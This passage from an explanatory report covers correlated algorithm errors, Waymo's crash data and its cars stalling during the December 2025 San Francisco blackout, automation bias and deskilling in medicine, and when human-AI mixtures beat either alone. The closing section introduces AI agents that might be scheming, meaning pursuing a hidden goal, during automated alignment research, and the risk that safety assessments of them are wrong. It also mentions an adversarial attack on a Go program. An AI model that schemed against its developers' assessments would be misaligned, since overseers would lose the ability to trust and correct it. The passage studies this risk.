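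They propose addressing both worries by combining the separate algorithms into one. They simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates under three arrangements: all firms shared a single estimate of each candidate, each firm used its own estimate, or all firms shared the average of those separate estimates. The shared average produced the best hires, the separate estimates came close behind, and the single estimate was further back. With the average, every decision used all of the firms' collective information instead of one firm's fraction of it. Pooling information also gave the best results in a simulation of hiring over many years.

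The factory could also run three different programs on one machine and reject a part if any of them flags it. This would miss exactly the same faults as three machines that each run one of the programs, because redundancy depends on how differently the programs work, not on how many machines run them. A power cut to the single machine would stop all three programs at once, though.

Hedden and Raghavan admit that a combined algorithm may be impractical. Pooling the judgments of every hiring manager would require continuing to ask all of them, which might defeat the purpose of automating the work. Combining models also can't create differences between them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that no way of weighting its nine models yielded a third independent vote.

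Whether a firm can create those differences depends on what causes the shared errors. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) analyse the chance that several models all get the same case wrong. Training is partly random, so if a model got a case wrong by chance, training more models on the same data can help, because some of them will probably get it right. If the data caused the error, more training runs don't help much, and the firm needs new data.

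If a type of fault appears in one training example in 1,000, a set of 1,000 random examples has a 37% chance of not including it, in which case every model trained on that set may miss it. With 3,000 examples the chance falls to 5%, and with 7,000 to about 0.1%. If the factory trains three models on the same 1,000 examples, the chance that none of them was trained on an example of the fault is still 37%.

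## What happened when robotaxis met a citywide blackout?

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the American market for robotaxis, or taxis that drive themselves. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. These are the rates per million miles:

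| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

Waymo's cars had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, where average drivers would have had about 58. Nearly half of the reduction in injury crashes comes from having fewer collisions between vehicles at intersections: 15 instead of an expected 404. Injuries from rear-end crashes fell by only about half. The figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

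The human rates come from police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles, excluding those on freeways. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because people don't report about 32% of them. Without that correction, that rate would be about 2.6, still nearly four times Waymo's. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbags, so those comparisons probably favour the human drivers.

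Waymo does this analysis itself, but it uses crash reports that other researchers can check. Some safety advocates consider the data incomplete, according to Hawkins's *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the crash rate per million miles was falling.

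Another objection is that robotaxis drive many miles empty. The climate campaigner Hatlestad (2026) points out in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that nearly half of Waymo's 121 million miles in California over 18 months had no passengers. Counting only half the miles would double Waymo's injury rate to about 1.3, which is still roughly a third of the human rate. Even this adjustment is too harsh on Waymo, since taxis with human drivers also travel empty between fares.

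The comparison has a more serious gap for a city's emergency planning. It includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, so a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for half an hour doesn't affect the crash rate.

### The evening of 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights began to go dark around noon. Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area over the next eleven hours, in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services.

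Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. When a car is uncertain whether to go, it can request confirmation from a remote worker. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the worker sends advice about the safest action but doesn't drive the car, which normally then moves off.

For several hours this worked. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). At about 5 p.m., however, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and replies slowed. Cars waiting for a reply stayed where they were. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

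At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of the cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended its service about ten minutes later. It had been recalling some cars to the depot since about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power, and it now hurried to park or recall the rest. But nobody seems to have told the mayor right away. According to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), Lurie sent five messages in three hours, and the chief executive wrote at 8:24 p.m. that all the reported locations were clear.

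At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which was the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

The magazine Fast Company later examined hundreds of pages of public records. GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли*, a Russian-language summary of the magazine's investigation, reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the phone with the company. Calls to 911 had risen by 40% at the time. One city employee waited on hold for nearly an hour, according to testimony in Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*.

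Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Waymo had only 829 cars there, so SFCTA's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis must be a count of stops. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, but people had to retrieve it in at least 63 cases.

Neither number measures exactly how much traffic the cars blocked. Waymo says that ordinary congestion caused some of the 1,593 stops and that some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way. But two minutes is only the minimum length of a stop, and at a city hearing in March 2026 Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

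### A queue of 800 cars

Waymo told the same hearing that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the blackout, so this staffing is enough only if the cars seldom need help and don't all need it at once.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city has $N$ cars, that each one makes $r$ requests an hour, and that a worker takes $s$ minutes to answer a request. The number of workers needed to keep up is

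$$\frac{N r s}{60}$$

If 800 cars each send one request an hour and each request takes a minute to answer, the requests keep about 13 workers busy. A company with 40 workers has plenty to spare. If a blackout raises the rate to ten requests per car per hour, 8,000 requests arrive every hour but the 40 workers can answer only 2,400, so the backlog grows by 5,600 requests an hour.

In practice the queue can't get that long, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't ask again. But the queue stops growing only because most of the cars are stuck. If each car drives for an average of six minutes between requests, and 40 workers answer 40 requests a minute, the system settles at about 240 cars moving and 560 standing still, with each car waiting an average of 14 minutes for an answer. More than half the fleet is stationary within about ten minutes of the start of the surge, so a manager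 who takes an hour to react is far too late to prevent this.

Preventing the queue would take more than 100 workers, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

The example leaves out some things that make matters worse. Smith noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. Answering a car first doesn't help if the car in front of it is waiting for an answer too. Smith also suspected that the industry had poor systems for sorting requests when there are too many, which would add to the delays caused by the shortage of workers.

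Waymo attributes the stranding to the backlog, while CBS News says the mobile phone network failed and the cars lost contact with the company. Both could have contributed, and in either case the stranding was a common-cause failure, because cars all over the city were relying on the same support.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had few cars on the road. It is sensible for a single car to wait a moment for confirmation at a dark intersection, but hundreds of cars doing so produced the queue. Testing one car at a time would not have revealed the problem.

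### Why human drivers didn't need a helpdesk

In a fleet of 800 taxis with human drivers, each taxi has its own decision-maker. If the blackout requires ten times as many decisions, each driver has more to do, but nobody has to wait for a shared pool of workers to catch up. A driver who freezes at one intersection also doesn't affect the judgment of a driver across town.

People don't cope perfectly with dark traffic lights. Gridlock spread through the city that evening, police officers had to direct traffic, and Waymo reported erratic driving by others in its filing. But a driver stuck in a jam can respond to people nearby. A firefighter can shout at the driver to back up, and the driver can mount the kerb to let the fire engine through. With an empty robotaxi, the firefighter may have to phone the company or switch off the driving system and move the car. According to GSMinfo, police officers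 in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty Waymo to make it contact support.

Smith argues that this matters for how regulators should classify the cars. A "level 4" vehicle can handle all the driving in its permitted conditions and reach a safe state without a person's help. Level 3 cars still need a person to take over, and Smith thinks a car arguably belongs in that category if, when it needs advice, it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't.

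Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, blames the rules instead. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but that regulators had required one, and that less human involvement would make the cars safer. The queue arithmetic partly supports him, since a car that never asks for help can't get stuck waiting for it. But whether the cars can safely stop asking depends on how often the remote workers would have told them not to go.

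### Fixes, rules and two more strandings

Waymo's fixes mostly reduce the number of requests. The company can now mark part of a city as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation at dark signals less often. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an alert, which should let managers act before the queue builds up. Waymo told the city hearing that it had also trained its emergency hotline staff further and introduced a way to prioritise the most urgent problems. It apologised for being so hard to reach, but wouldn't say how many remote workers it has per car or when it would add more.

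Regulators took longer to get the facts. In January 2026, a Waymo representative told the state commission that the company's stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" but declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Waymo disclosed the number of stops three weeks later. It also told the commission that the blackout raised no safety issue requiring new rules.

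California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, adopted new rules in April. They let the department place specific restrictions on a fleet without banning it, and let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). From 2028, the state will also fine companies whose robotaxis obstruct emergency vehicles, according to TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026).

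The cars got stranded again on 4 July 2026, even though the traffic lights were working. Dozens of Waymos stood in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in the Presidio, a large park. Some ran out of power and had to be towed (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). The mayor then asked the state what could be done (Barmann, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, 2026).

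On 18 November a storm flooded parts of the city. Waymo had been watching the forecast and had already reduced the number of cars on the road, but at least five still got stuck. One rider spent half an hour in a car at a flooded intersection before remote workers got it into the right-hand lane, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Another car stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes on Oak Street (Barmann, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, 2026). Waymo suspended its service late that morning.

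In May, Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars because some had driven onto flooded roads in Texas. It then tightened the restrictions on driving in bad weather and worked on its software. TuttoTech suggests that the cars now stop when they can't tell whether a flooded road is passable. If so, Waymo reduced the risk of driving into deep water partly by making its cars more likely to block the road. That is probably better for the passengers, but it holds up everyone behind them.

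When another storm approached a few days later, Waymo talked to the city in advance and took its cars off the road at 4 a.m. on 23 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). During the blackout, it had kept the service running until the streets were jammed.

### A teething problem or a missing measure?

Waymo's defenders can reasonably treat the blackout as an early fault outweighed by a large gain in safety. The harm officials described that night was mostly delay. Published crash rates imply that Waymo's cars have had about 30 fewer serious crashes in the San Francisco area than average drivers would have had over the same 82 million miles. When the fleet was driving about four million miles a week, Waymo estimated that its cars were preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days, or about 45 a year. Bringing back human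 drivers because of the blackout would mean accepting those crashes to avoid a queue that Waymo has found ways to shorten.

Full automation is also hard to blame for the failure, which happened where the cars still depended on people. The cars kept moving through the crossings they handled without human help.

Critics reply that the crash rate leaves out much of what a city needs from drivers. San Francisco's bus drivers have recorded more than 100 problems with Waymo cars, and the city's emergency department logs dozens of incidents a month, according to GSMinfo. In Austin, police describe robotaxis that failed to recognise funeral processions or drove into areas the police had closed. The engineer Missy Cummings estimates that each such delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found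 Waymo has a lower rate of serious crashes but creates new problems for emergency crews.

Human drivers also block buses and double-park, but nobody has published how often they do so per million miles, so 100 complaints from bus drivers can't show that robotaxis are worse than the drivers they replace. Waymo could help by releasing its data on where its cars stop and for how long. It reports this data to the state but, as Hatlestad complains, keeps it largely secret from the public.

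The repeated strandings are better evidence for the critics. Marking an area as blacked out does nothing about a crowd or a flood, yet in all three cases the cars ended up stopped in streets that other people needed. Waymo can keep fixing the triggers one by one, but the next emergency may bring a new one. A more general remedy would be for a car to leave the traffic lane by itself before it waits for help, though this won't always be possible in a jam or a flood.

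Waymo's trouble on freeways shows that even a known trigger can be hard to fix. In May 2026, seven of its cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo recalled the whole fleet, updated the software and returned to freeways in July. By November, three of its cars had driven into another construction zone. California's DMV then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo says the latest incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Its comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so its strong crash record doesn't resolve the DMV's concern about freeways.

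The evidence clearly favours the robotaxis on ordinary days, but much less is known about how they would perform in a disaster bigger than the blackout. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars will cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could cut the power and the phone network at the same time, when ambulances most need clear streets. Mayor Lurie, once a champion of Waymo, now wants companies to prove that their cars can handle emergencies before deploying them.

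The danger also depends on how many robotaxis there are, and Waymo now has more than 4,000. Stranded cars can trap one another, so doubling the number in a city could more than double the blockage. Taking them off the road before a storm avoids this, but people then need other ways to travel. San Francisco still has buses, private cars and human taxi drivers. If robotaxis had replaced most of these, the same precaution would leave people without transport during a flood, when some might need to evacuate.

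## Is a mixture of people and machines safer than either alone?

San Francisco could take its robotaxis off the road before a storm because it still had human drivers. Many automated systems have a more direct human backup, a person who watches the machine, checks its output or takes over when it fails. This should be very safe if the person works as well beside the machine as alone, because they would then catch most of what the machine misses.

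### The job that is left over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why that assumption often fails. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate everything they can and leave operators the tasks they don't know how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

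Taking over from an automatic system requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. After years of watching the system, an expert may be a beginner again, and has to take over when something has gone wrong with the process and controlling it needs more skill than usual.

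The operator also has to know what the process is doing. In plants run by hand, operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over within seconds can't do that, and Waymo's remote workers had a similar problem whenever they got a request for advice from a car they hadn't been following.

Watching an automatic system is hard, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct.

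A harder problem is that the operator has to judge the decisions of a machine that was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". People face the same problem when they review research by an AI that is better at research than they are.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift or practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general strategies. If stopping the process is simple and inexpensive, the machine should shut it down. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. Some early systems depended on people who had learned the job before automation, and their successors would not have that experience.

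Air France Flight 447 is a well-known example. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot switched itself off, leaving two co-pilots to fly by hand at night while the captain rested. Valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute, and the aircraft would probably have been fine if the pilots had held its pitch and engine power steady. But one of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded repeatedly, but the crew never recovered. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

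Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers on how people work with automation. They expect that office workers will similarly come to rely on software that runs a process successfully, forget how the process works, and struggle when the software fails. However, most of the research they reviewed concerns the control of complex technical systems, and offices usually have more time to sort out a failure.

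### When the checker copies the machine

A person who checks a machine's work may also stop checking independently, because people tend to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. This tendency is called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

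No system in clinical use makes that many errors, and no patient's health depended on the answers. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine.

People can also be misled by a machine that flags nothing. Ten British breast-screening readers examined images with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% when working alone but only 39% when working with the AI. The readers' errors had become correlated with the AI's, so a hospital that assumed they were independent would expect the typical reader to miss 29 of every 100 cancers that the AI missed, when the reader would actually miss 61. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of cases that the AI got wrong.

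Training may not prevent people from being misled by a machine's errors. In a trial with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, those who received advice with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

People and machines together can do better overall despite automation bias. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read the images in the standard way. It also cut the reading workload by 44%, and cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common. Even if the readers became worse at finding cancers that the AI missed, the extra cancers they found with its help outnumbered any they missed as a result.

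### Do doctors lose their skills?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in roughly the three months after.

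Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%. This was no higher than before doctors had the AI, but the AI still seemed to help when the researchers compared days with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues point out that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI in the same way if using it makes doctors worse when they work without it.

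The study was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The fall was largest in the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as you would expect if those rates were high partly by chance. The number of advanced adenomas per patient didn't change. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

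A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a growth at least five millimetres across:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
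| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group's results after losing the AI differed significantly from its results before getting it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. In the Polish study, by contrast, the doctors were still using it on other days. A temporary loss would fit the short time span, since doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience probably didn't forget in three months what an adenoma looks like, but may have looked less carefully. Even a temporary loss would be a problem for a hospital that relies on its doctors as a backup, because it would need them when the AI breaks down during everyday use. The Polish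 study is closer to that situation than the Norwegian one.

### When does a mixture beat both?

Most studies of AI assistance measure whether AI helps people, but not whether people help AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

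The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the mixture beat both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI's own by 0.54. One group of researchers tested the same set-up on different tasks, with these rates of correct answers:

| | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Identifying birds |
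|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one also can't tell which of the AI's verdicts to overrule. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied.

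The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has since become better than people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, more tasks now resemble the hotel reviews than the birds. The analysis also found that people and AI got better results together when creating something than when choosing between options, though the average gain on creative tasks could have been due to chance.

Later trials on medical diagnosis fit the pattern. In one that Sánchez reports, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. They scored 76% with GPT-4, an older language model, and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial didn't test why the doctors gained so little, but they may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

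The gap was even wider among the general public. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and whether to stay at home, call an ambulance or do something in between. Some used one of three language models, and a control group didn't. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than the control group. Many left out details the model needed, or didn't use the correct suggestions it gave them.

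Removing the person can't close this gap, because only the patient knows where it hurts. The models did well alone because someone had already picked out and written down the relevant facts. At home, the patient has to do that, and a better model would need to ask the right questions.

Other mixtures do better than people alone. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports a trial of 68 students in which those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. This comparison doesn't show whether the students with the model did better than the model would have done alone.

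A study of medical diagnosis provides better evidence that people can add something to AI. Researchers combined more than 40,000 diagnoses by doctors, covering over 2,100 written cases, with diagnoses from five language models. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, the mixed groups were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone because the two made systematically different errors that cancelled out. A doctor would often know the answer when the models didn't, and vice versa.

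In that study, the doctors gave their diagnoses without seeing the AI's, and a formula combined the answers. The AI therefore couldn't mislead the doctors, and no doctor could overrule it on a hunch. In the GPT-4 trial, the doctors had to combine the answers themselves. A hospital could copy the better method by asking the doctor first and combining the answers afterwards, but it would still need a doctor's full attention for every case.

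### Counting the same evidence twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical model of when a person stops being useful. The person and the AI both try to estimate a number, such as how severe a patient's illness is, from many small clues. The person has seen some of the clues and the AI has seen others. Each averages the clues it has seen to make an estimate, and the person then combines the two estimates.

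The more clues an estimate uses, the more precise it is. Let $\tau_H$ be the precision of the person's estimate, $\tau_A$ that of the AI's, and $\tau_0$ the precision of what everybody knew beforehand. The overlap, $\lambda$, is the share of the AI's clues that the person has already seen.

A person who combines their own estimate with the AI's perfectly knows how much the two overlap and counts only the new information in the AI's. They always improve on the AI, however good it gets, as long as they have seen at least one clue that it hasn't. But people often treat two sources as independent when they aren't, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. For example, a doctor suspects pneumonia from an X-ray, then becomes much more confident when an AI agrees, even though it analysed the same X-ray.

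The model gives the expected squared error for the person alone, the AI alone, and a person who uses the AI but ignores the overlap:

$$L_H = \frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_H}, \qquad L_{AI} = \frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_A}, \qquad L_{H+AI} = \frac{1}{T} + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}$$

Here $T = \tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A$. The first part of $L_{H+AI}$ is the error if all the AI's clues were new to the person, and the second part is the cost of the overlap. Setting $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ to 1 gives these errors for two cases:

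| | AI twice as precise as the person, 40% overlap | AI as precise as the person, 80% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| AI alone | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Person with AI, ignoring overlap | 0.350 | 0.511 |
| Person with AI, combining perfectly | 0.327 | 0.474 |

In the first case, the AI helps the person a lot, but the person makes the AI's answer slightly worse. In the second case, the person and the AI together do worse than either alone. Yet the person has useful knowledge in both cases, because combining the two estimates perfectly would beat the AI.

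Comparing the last two formulas shows when the AI does better without the person. After some rearranging, the condition is

$$2\lambda\,\tau_A(\tau_0+\tau_A) > \tau_H(\tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A)$$

As the AI improves, the left side grows with the square of $\tau_A$, while the right side grows only in proportion to it. If there is any overlap, the left side eventually becomes larger, and from then on a person who ignores the overlap makes the AI's answer worse. More overlap makes the left side larger, so the AI reaches this point sooner.

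A second threshold determines when the AI starts to help the person. If the overlap is at most half, even a weak AI helps. Above half, a weak AI does harm, because it mostly repeats what the person already knows, and the person counts it again. With $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ still set to 1, the thresholds are as follows:

| Overlap | AI precision needed to help the person | AI precision at which it does better alone |
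|---|---|---|
| 10% | Any | 5.7 |
| 25% | Any | 2.6 |
| 50% | Any | 1.4 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 75% or more | The mixture is never best | 1.0 |

With an overlap of 10%, the AI has to be almost six times as precise as the person before it does better alone. With an overlap of 60%, it has to be only about 20% more precise. At 75% or more, whichever of the two is more precise should decide alone.

Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap depends mainly on the field and stays roughly the same as AI improves, unless the AI gets access to new kinds of information. If so, people will remain useful longest where they know things nobody has recorded, such as how a patient looked on entering the room. They also recommend training AI to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap, and teaching people to recognise repeated evidence.

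The model overstates how well people perform in some ways, because it assumes that they know exactly how precise the AI is and make only one kind of mistake. It doesn't cover other kinds, such as doctors dismissing a correct suggestion. It also averages over ordinary cases, so it can't show how much a person helps in a rare emergency.

### The partner who stopped helping

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the next year Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a tournament that allowed any mixture of people and machines. They used three ordinary computers and beat grandmasters who also had computers. Their strength was knowing which program to trust in each kind of position. For some years, people cited such teams as proof that a person with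 a machine would beat a machine alone.

Then chess programs improved so much that people who overruled them were far more likely to introduce an error than to correct one. In correspondence chess, where players can consult programs for days before each move, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws, so people can contribute very little.

Overlap between the partners would explain the decline. Both see the whole board, so the person has no information that the program lacks, and a program that examines millions of positions leaves little for the person to notice. A person who always played the program's moves would do no harm, but people find that hard. Vu and colleagues mention a laboratory experiment in which people working with automation much better than themselves felt they were contributing too little and intervened more often than necessary.

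Few jobs are like chess, where the person and the machine can both see everything that matters. Even in board games, a person could help if an opponent exploits a weakness in the machine. An amateur who has read about the ring attack on the Go program KataGo might see it coming while the program still rates its position as a certain win.

### What a bad mixture argues for

A mixture of people and machines can do worse than both people alone and machines alone, so a firm that automates half of a job and gets poor results can't tell from those results which half to change. It also needs to know how well the people and the machine each do alone, which many trials don't report. If the mixture does worse than people alone, the machine is harming their work, and the firm should consider removing it. If the mixture does worse than the machine alone, the firm should consider removing the person,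 or at least the person's power to overrule the machine. If both are true, the better of the two should work alone.

The score for people alone also depends on when the firm tests them. If the Polish results are right, a hospital that wants to know how good its doctors are as a backup should test them on days without AI, while they still use it on other days. A hospital considering giving up AI altogether should expect a rate closer to the one its doctors had before AI was introduced, as in the Norwegian trial.

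Sometimes the firm can change the person's role instead of choosing between the person and the machine. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, had 12 pilots fly a simulator while they monitored lights and gauges and dealt with targets on the ground. In one condition, a computer found the targets and fired the weapons. In another, the computer found the targets and the pilot fired. The pilots reacted faster to the lights and gauges when they did the firing themselves, although this gave them more to do. In the fully automated condition, they still had to watch whether the computer hit its targets, so the automation had replaced a small action with a monitoring task. The experiment was small, but it supports Bainbridge's view that watching a machine can be harder than working with it.

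Firms often automate gradually because it seems cautious. The machine first advises people, then acts under supervision, and finally acts alone. Each step is easy to reverse, but the middle steps may be the most dangerous, because people are losing practice while the system still depends on them to catch its errors. A firm that judges the machine by its results in those steps may give up on one that would have done better alone, or keep supervisors who no longer catch many errors.

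## Can research be handed over once AI beats researchers at every task?

AI companies are automating their own research gradually, too. By August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work, according to company figures cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Claude led a task if it did most of the work after a general request, while a person supervised, corrected and approved it.

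Some developers want to hand over alignment research in the same way. In 2023, a team at OpenAI set out to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* That team no longer exists, but the reason for its plan remains. If AI does the research that makes AI more capable while people do the safety research, safety will probably fall behind.

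Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticise a version of the plan in which developers first build agents that can do experimental work and confirm that they aren't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). These agents then help study the next generation, and each generation does more of the work until the agents beat people at every task and take charge of the research.

This research is supposed to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI is scheming. The assessment could be a formal report or one person's judgement. The estimate has to be low, and it also has to be calibrated, meaning that among many AIs rated at a 1% risk, about one in a hundred should be scheming. If the developers accept the assessment, they deploy the new AI, which then helps to assess its successor.

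Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could produce a convincing assessment that is catastrophically wrong, even if the AI doing the research isn't trying to sabotage it.

### Research without an answer key

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria and that people get systematically wrong. These are harder than judging whether a proof is valid, which experts can agree on, or recognising a bus in a photograph, which people do reliably even though the criteria are hard to write down exactly.

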